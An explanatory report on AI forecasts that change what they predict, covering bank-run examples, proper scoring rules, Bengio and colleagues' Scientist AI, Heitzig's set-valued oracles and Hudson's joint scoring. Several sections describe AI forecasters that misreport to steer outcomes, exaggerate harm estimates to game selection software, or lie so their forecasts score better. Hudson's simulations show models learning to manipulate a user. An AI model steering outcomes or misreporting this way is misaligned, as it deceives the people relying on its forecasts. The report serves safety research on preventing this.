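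Partial belief in a forecast can still lead people to act as if it were fully credible. In the bank with 100 depositors, withdrawing is the better choice if the chance of failure is above 1/6, or about 17%. Suppose a depositor puts that chance at 5%, then sees a forecast of 90% and gives it a weight of 0.55. The depositor's estimate rises to 52%, so the depositor withdraws. A forecast of 20%, given the same weight, would raise the estimate to only 13% and wouldn't change the depositor's decision to stay.

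AI agents that act for people may respond to predictions differently than those people would. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, by about 16 points among larger models and 21 among smaller ones. But *Human aversion?* (2025) found that an AI agent gave human predictions significantly less weight than algorithmic ones when making decisions, and penalised human errors more severely. The trust scores that AI systems reported also poorly predicted how much weight they gave human advice. Since credibility depends on actions, the *Human aversion?* result is more relevant here, though it may not apply to newer agents.

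### Private answers and public numbers

Readers of a published forecast know that others have seen it, while a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. If 80 of the bank's 100 depositors privately ask a chatbot and it predicts that the bank will fail, each may still leave their money in, like the 80 people who received separate letters, because they don't know that the others got the same answer.

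AI answers differ from the letters in an important way, though. Liu and Sinchaisri note that anyone can often anticipate or reproduce a widely available AI's answer by asking it the same question. A depositor can therefore find out roughly what other depositors would be told, but not how many have asked.

Suppose everyone who asks the chatbot is told the bank will fail and withdraws, while everyone else stays. If a depositor thinks each of the other 99 has a 50% chance of having asked, the chance that more than 60 withdraw and the bank fails is only about 1%, so the depositor should stay. If the depositor instead thinks each has a 60% chance of having asked, the chance of failure rises to about 40%, and the depositor should withdraw. A modest increase in how many people are believed to use the chatbot could therefore start a run, even if the number of users stayed the same.

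Personalised answers make this reasoning harder, because a user can no longer assume that others would receive the same answer. A chatbot that personalises its answers could therefore be less effective at coordinating its users. But personalisation may also make each user trust the answer more. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a person combines their own prior estimate, an adviser's recommendation and a personal AI's answer. If they consider all three equally precise, they give the AI's answer a weight of 33%. If they also think that half of the uncertainty concerns personal circumstances that only the AI knows about, the weight rises to 45%.

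Some AI forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published predictions from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of human experts and the Metaculus community in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Preseen also has public pages forecasting whether the NASDAQ share index will fall at least 65% from its peak by the end of 2030 and who will win a US Senate seat, among other questions. Investors and voters could react to these forecasts, but a public page doesn't help people coordinate if few of them know that others read it.

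If a newspaper reports that several AI services predict that a bank will fail, its readers learn both the forecast and that many others have seen it. Press coverage can therefore extend a forecast's influence to people who never use AI.

AI agents might be able to anticipate each other's reactions to a forecast even if no newspaper publishes it. Suppose 80 depositors let agents built on the same model manage their money. If each agent knows about the others, it can expect them to reach the same conclusion from the same forecast. But an agent that doesn't know how many similar agents manage deposits is as uncertain about what other depositors will do as a person who gets a forecast privately from a chatbot.

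### Competition and shared models

Competition can keep each forecaster's influence small because people with good alternatives depend less on any one provider, as in Hardt and colleagues' model. Liu and Sinchaisri add that a rival adviser who can predict a chatbot's advice can adjust their own to offset it.

Suppose an adviser wants a client to estimate 50, the client's initial estimate is also 50, and the client's AI assistant says 90. The client averages their own estimate with those of every source they consult, and has a 50% chance of asking the AI. If the adviser recommends 50, the client's final estimate averages 56.7. The adviser can reduce that average to 51.5 by recommending about 37.7. The adviser can't remove the AI's influence completely, because the client still ends up near 44 without the AI's answer and near 59 with it.

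Competition can also leave several possible outcomes without letting any forecaster choose between them. For example, five AI services might share the S-shaped audience from earlier, each with an influence weight of 0.15. The outcome is 50% if nobody makes a forecast. If all five announce the same forecast of 18%, 50% or 82%, they will all be right. But if four announce 50% and one announces 82%, the outcome is about 56%, so the fifth service is wrong by 26 points. Once the others have made their forecasts, each service has only one forecast that would be accurate.

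But if all five services use the same underlying model, a company that controls it could have as much influence as a single forecaster with a weight of 0.75. The number of independent models may therefore matter more than the number of services.

Different models' forecasts can also move together because they use the same market prices. Good Judgment argues that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market does if they are anchored to market prices, but that its own superforecasters can resist an overreaction to the news. Suppose a false rumour raises the market's estimate of an event from 50% to 60%, and an AI repeats the market's latest estimate as its forecast in each round. If 90% of the market adopts that forecast each time and the rest return to 50%, the error fades as slowly as it does with the proportional audience, and the estimate is still 53.5% after ten rounds.

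Samaya has so far trained its AI mostly on public documents such as company filings, news reports and interviews. Its chief executive told Roberts that the company would probably add analysts' notes for future earnings forecasts, but worried that they could bias the AI. Adding the notes might improve individual forecasts but also make Samaya's errors more like the analysts'.

### What superhuman skill adds

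A forecaster can earn trust even if its good record comes from questions its forecasts don't affect. Investors who see that Samaya beat the consensus on earnings for 40 companies may start following its forecasts of share prices. Its earnings record is unusually good evidence of skill, since its forecasts couldn't have influenced the results. But the record doesn't show that Samaya can predict how investors will react to its own forecasts.

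The two kinds of skill can lead to very different forecasts. For the S-shaped audience, with an outcome of 20% without a forecast and an influence weight of 0.9, the only accurate forecasts are about 4%, 54% and 88%. A forecaster who could perfectly predict what would happen without a forecast would announce 20%, and the outcome would be about 9%. A forecaster who also understood the audience could choose any of the three accurate forecasts, though the 54% forecast is unstable.

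Superhuman skill can help an influential forecaster find self-consistent forecasts, which remain accurate after people react to them. It can also increase a forecaster's influence by earning trust. But it doesn't widen the range of possible accurate forecasts if nobody consults the forecaster.

Harford worries about the influence of AI forecasting as much as its accuracy. He points out that people often make predictions to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems. A company could use a trusted forecaster to push events in its favor, but only if the forecast reached enough people and the situation allowed it to come true.

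Harford also thinks people lose something when they ask for a forecast instead of working it out themselves. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think about several possible futures, and research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues suggests that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. Someone who is simply given a forecast misses these benefits, even if the forecast is accurate.

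More outcomes could also become possible if people think less independently. In Angeletos and Werning's model, several equilibria are possible when the precision of public information, divided by the square root of the precision of private estimates, exceeds about 2.51. If both precisions are 4, the ratio is 2. If people then stop researching the bank themselves and the precision of their private estimates falls to 1, the ratio rises to 4.

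AI could have the opposite effect if it helped each depositor investigate the bank and reach a better estimate of their own, provided the depositors' errors were largely independent. If every depositor asked the same model and got an answer with the same error, their separate conversations would work more like a public report.

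## What a wider choice does to a forecaster's incentives, and ways to narrow it

The newspaper's AI in the bank-run example could accurately announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. Since any of the three would be accurate, the choice may depend on where its training happened to start, the interests of the company that owns it, or how its developers score its forecasts.

### Why scores favour extreme forecasts

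Developers and forecasting contests often use proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by being honest, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, is calculated for a yes-or-no event as twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. A forecast of 90% earns 0.98 if the event happens and −0.62 if it doesn't. If 90% is accurate, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.82. An accurate forecast of 50% earns only 0.50.

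This difference is harmless if the forecaster has no influence, since some events are easier to predict than others. But a forecaster who could make either forecast come true would earn 0.82 by announcing 90% and 0.50 by announcing 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only an honest forecast gets the best average score. The average score of an accurate forecast, plotted against the forecast, curves upwards, so the best-scoring accurate forecast is always the highest or lowest one available. If the rule treats an event and its opposite alike, the forecast furthest from 50% scores best. Other proper rules favour a particular outcome. For example, a rule can give an accurate forecast of p an average score of p², so the forecaster always scores higher by making the event likelier.

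Under the quadratic rule, the newspaper's AI would score 0.52 on average for an accurate forecast of 60%, and 0.82 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%. It therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer a bank that will probably be fine to one that will probably suffer a run.

### A reason to be slightly wrong

An influential forecaster can often score even higher with an inaccurate forecast. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the average score is 0.89, which is higher than any accurate forecast would score. An AI that maximised this score would make a run very likely and exaggerate how likely it was.

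The same incentive exists when only one forecast is accurate. Suppose an event has a 75% chance if nobody makes a forecast, and a forecaster with w = 0.25 has a proportional audience. The only accurate forecast is 75%. Under the logarithmic rule, where the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, this forecast scores −0.562 on average. Announcing 82.5% raises the chance of the event to 76.9% and scores −0.551. The forecaster gets a slightly better score by giving up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

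The bounds that Oesterheld and colleagues derive show how large this error can be with a proportional audience, where the slope of the response equals w:

| w | Largest error, logarithmic rule | Largest error, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 11.2 points | 25 points |

The incentive to misreport therefore grows with influence, even while influence is still far too low for a second accurate forecast to exist. At w = 0.05, readers might not notice the error.

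When w is above ½, a forecast can have a small error even though it has greatly changed the event's chance. Suppose an event has a 60% chance without a forecast, and w is 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which raises the chance to 90%. The forecast is ten points too high, but it has made the event 30 points more likely.

These examples aren't rare. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an audience for which only one forecast is accurate but a different one scores higher. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is 0% or 100%. In their simulation of 948 random responses with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring list of five probabilities was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true one.

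A better scoring rule can solve only part of the problem. If an event has two possible outcomes and the slope of the response has a known limit, some proper rules can make the error arbitrarily small. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for forecasts near 67% and a few cents for forecasts near 50%. An AI trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, the rule would still favour the highest or lowest accurate forecast.

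### Whether a trained predictor would use its influence

These results assume a forecaster that maximises its score and accounts for its own influence, which ordinary training may not produce. In a forum post, Treutlein and Hudson analyse training that adjusts each forecast towards the observed outcome, as if the forecast had not influenced it. Like the repeated retraining described earlier, this training can settle only on self-consistent forecasts. Its starting point determines which one it reaches, and it doesn't favour the one with the highest score.

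The incentive can return if developers select among trained models. Suppose a lab trains several versions of a forecaster for the S-shaped audience with b = 20% and w = 0.9. Some versions settle on 4% and others on 88%, and both forecasts are accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the 4% forecast scores 0.92 and the 88% forecast scores 0.79. If the lab keeps the version with the best score, it will choose one that makes the event unlikely, even though no version's training rewarded influence. Treutlein and Hudson warn that an automated search for the best training settings could have a similar effect.

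*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) suggests four ways the incentive could arise, including selection. A model might also learn to search for high-scoring forecasts. It might learn from historical data, which it can't influence, and then apply what it learned where it does have influence. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right training makes such steering unlikely. In the proposed system, Scientist AI, a Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. Training never rewards a forecast for what happens after its release, and developers don't use those effects to choose among versions. The Predictor can still learn to predict what its forecasts would cause. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this approach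 with current frontier models, whose training can reward predictions for their effects.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to arise by accident, because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 10,000 dangerous replies, 100 to each user. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

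Bengio and colleagues' theorem shows, without assuming independence, that the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and the second is the factor by which training could multiply that share. They expect the product to be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous Predictors, but nobody can calculate either number in practice.

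The argument about many errors is less reassuring about a single influential forecast. The Predictor can choose between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run in one answer, and neither forecast is an error. Bengio and colleagues therefore give this choice to separate software, which selects among the self-consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

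Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, warns that if an oracle has several self-consistent answers, it could learn to exploit any rule it uses to pick one. Moving the rule into separate software helps, but the software may still depend on the Predictor's estimates. For example, if the software picks the forecast with the lowest estimated harm, the Predictor could get it to announce 90% instead of 10% by exaggerating the harm from announcing 10%.

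Bengio and colleagues design their training to give the Predictor no motive to do this, while Heitzig also wants to remove the opportunity. Neither paper tests a trained system. One biased choice by a widely trusted forecaster could affect many people, so removing the opportunity seems safer, though it has drawbacks too.

Hudson's experiments show what can happen when training rewards a model for influencing a user's choice. In a simple simulated environment, models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose one. Models trained with this reward predicted the results of the chosen action well but became much less accurate across all the actions. The user's results also stopped improving earlier. Hudson added the reward on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often such an incentive would arise by accident.

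### Publishing less

A forecaster can reduce its influence by telling fewer people or by publishing after people have acted. With the S-shaped audience and b = 50%, cutting w from 0.75 to 0.5 leaves 50% as the only accurate forecast. But a warning that arrives after a bank has failed doesn't help its depositors, and a private forecast gives the few people who see it an advantage over everyone else.

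Another option is to forecast only the near future. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, mention Covid-19 forecasts that were limited to the short term so that new public health measures would have little time to change the numbers. Such forecasts are less useful for planning.

A forecaster could also publish what would happen if nobody learned of the forecast. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because someone has now read the forecast. In the earlier turnout example, publishing the no-forecast figure of 50% would raise turnout to 55%.

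Bengio and colleagues propose withholding only the forecasts that would do harm. Their system withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecaster says nothing, and the threshold is 0.5. The system would then withhold any forecast that raised the chance of failure to about 8% or more.

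Small increases can still add up. If ten published forecasts each raised the log-odds of the bank's failure by 0.4, and the effects accumulated, its chance of failure would rise from 5% to 74%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each forecast's effect doesn't guarantee a limit on the total.

Withholding a forecast also works only if people don't take the silence itself as a forecast. Depositors may take it as a forecast of failure if they know that the forecaster stays silent only about banks in trouble. The forecaster could avoid this by also staying silent about some healthy banks, but it would then be even less useful.

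### Forecasts that name the response

A forecaster can also say what will happen under each possible response instead of hiding the forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents many infections, which always occur without it. As with the regulator who rescues failing banks, no single probability can be accurate. But the forecaster can accurately say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

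Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is sure to exist only when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. Suppose a forecast of infections is conditional on whether policymakers order distancing. In the simplest case, separation means that the forecast affects infections only by changing that decision, and that nothing else influences both the decision and infections. If frightened readers also stay at home without being ordered to, the condition has to include their behaviour too.

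The method therefore suits a few decision makers with clear options better than a crowd. Climate scientists can forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. A forecaster can also tell the bank's 100 depositors that the bank will fail if more than 60 of them withdraw, but each depositor mainly wants to know whether that many will.

Conditional forecasts can also give the forecaster a new reason to lie. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster gives a single number, 70% scores best because it is the closest forecast to the resulting 90% risk that doesn't trigger the extra care.

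Suppose the hospital asks for a forecast for each option. If the forecaster honestly puts the risk at 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the patients get extra care, and the accurate 20% forecast earns 0.68 under the quadratic rule. If the forecaster falsely says that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital doesn't provide it, and the accurate 90% forecast earns 0.82. The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie, because the hospital never sees what extra care would have done.

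### Changing what forecasters earn

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two forecasters both tell the hospital that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital doesn't provide the extra care, both are right about the 90% risk without it, and each earns zero.

Either forecaster could do better by telling the truth. If one says that extra care would cut the risk to 20%, and the hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast for each option, the patients get the care. The honest forecaster scores 0.68 and the other scores −0.445, so the honest one's reward is the difference, 1.125. A forecaster no longer gains by making patients' deaths more predictable, because that raises both scores equally.

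Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and gets honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can produce that result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. The decision maker can handle many options by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options.

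In Hudson's simulated environment, joint scoring kept models from learning to manipulate the user and reduced manipulation they had already learned. The version that worked best compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, so joint scoring doesn't necessarily require two separate AI systems.

However, the proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the method only in a simulation. The basic version also gives forecasters little reason to be precise about options that the decision maker rejects. And it wouldn't deter two forecasters with the same owner if that owner could make more from the bank's failure than the scores are worth.

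Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring the gap between a forecast and the probability it produces, so that forecasters earn no bonus for predictable events. Estimating the square of this gap without bias requires at least two yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a forecaster announces 90% for each of two similar towns, and their outcomes are independent. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting each outcome from 0.9 and multiplying the two differences gives, on average, the squared gap.

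Every accurate forecast then has an expected penalty of zero, so the penalty gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 90% to 50% when both would be accurate. But the method doesn't work for events that happen only once, such as a particular national election. It also leaves the forecaster free to choose among the accurate forecasts for some other reason.

### When forecasters read each other

Joint scoring is designed for a decision maker who compares forecasts and chooses an action. A crowd of depositors doesn't do this, and competing forecasters may still agree on one of several self-consistent forecasts.

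Suppose 20 equally influential forecasters predict a bank run, and depositors respond to the average forecast as the newspaper's readers do. If all 20 announce 90%, they are all correct. If one announces 10% instead, the average falls to 86% and the chance of a run to 87%. The dissenter is wrong by 77 percentage points and the others by three. Paying each forecaster for beating the others would make dissent even less attractive. The same is true if all 20 announce 10% and one switches to 90%.

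The forecasters don't have to plan this. If they each keep changing their forecast to match the latest result, they all end up at 90% when their first forecasts average more than 60%, and at 10% when the average is lower.

Treutlein and Hudson find something similar in a model of prediction markets. If each trader has little weight, the market's equilibrium is close to a self-consistent forecast, because traders who have little effect on the outcome gain little by misreporting. Competition can therefore make forecasts more accurate without determining which accurate forecast the group reaches. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety argument still holds when several Predictors interact.

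### Answering with a range

Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking one. A rule fixed in advance requires the oracle to report the smallest set that contains the resulting probability, whichever part of the set readers act on.

If the oracle reports an interval, it often runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated forecasting would reach from there. This holds if the response has no jumps and never falls as the forecast rises, and if the outcome after announcing a range lies within the range of outcomes that announcing its individual values would produce.

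In the turnout example, repeated forecasting from 50% gives 55%, 57.5%, 58.75% and so on towards 60%, so the oracle reports a range of 50–60%. Readers who take this to mean 50% help produce turnout of 55%, and those who take it to mean 60% help produce 60%, so both results are within the range. When a forecast has no influence, the range shrinks to a single number.

The drawback is a vaguer answer. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 40% chance of a run without a forecast. Repeated forecasting lowers this to 10%, so the oracle reports 10–40%. If depositors should withdraw when the chance of failure is above 17%, as in the earlier game, this range doesn't settle whether they should withdraw. It also leaves out 90%, which would have been accurate too. Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but here it would report 10–90%, which gives depositors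 almost no information.

If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, it can have gaps. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, but a vague answer unsettles people and pulls the outcome towards 40%. The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%.

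The rule removes the choice among accurate forecasts, but the answer still depends on the oracle's estimate of what would happen without a forecast. If the oracle puts the chance of a bank run at 59%, it reports 10–59%, but at 61% it reports 61–90%. A small mistake or a deliberate bias in this estimate could change the answer completely. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to reports it never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how to do this, since only the published report produces an outcome to learn from.
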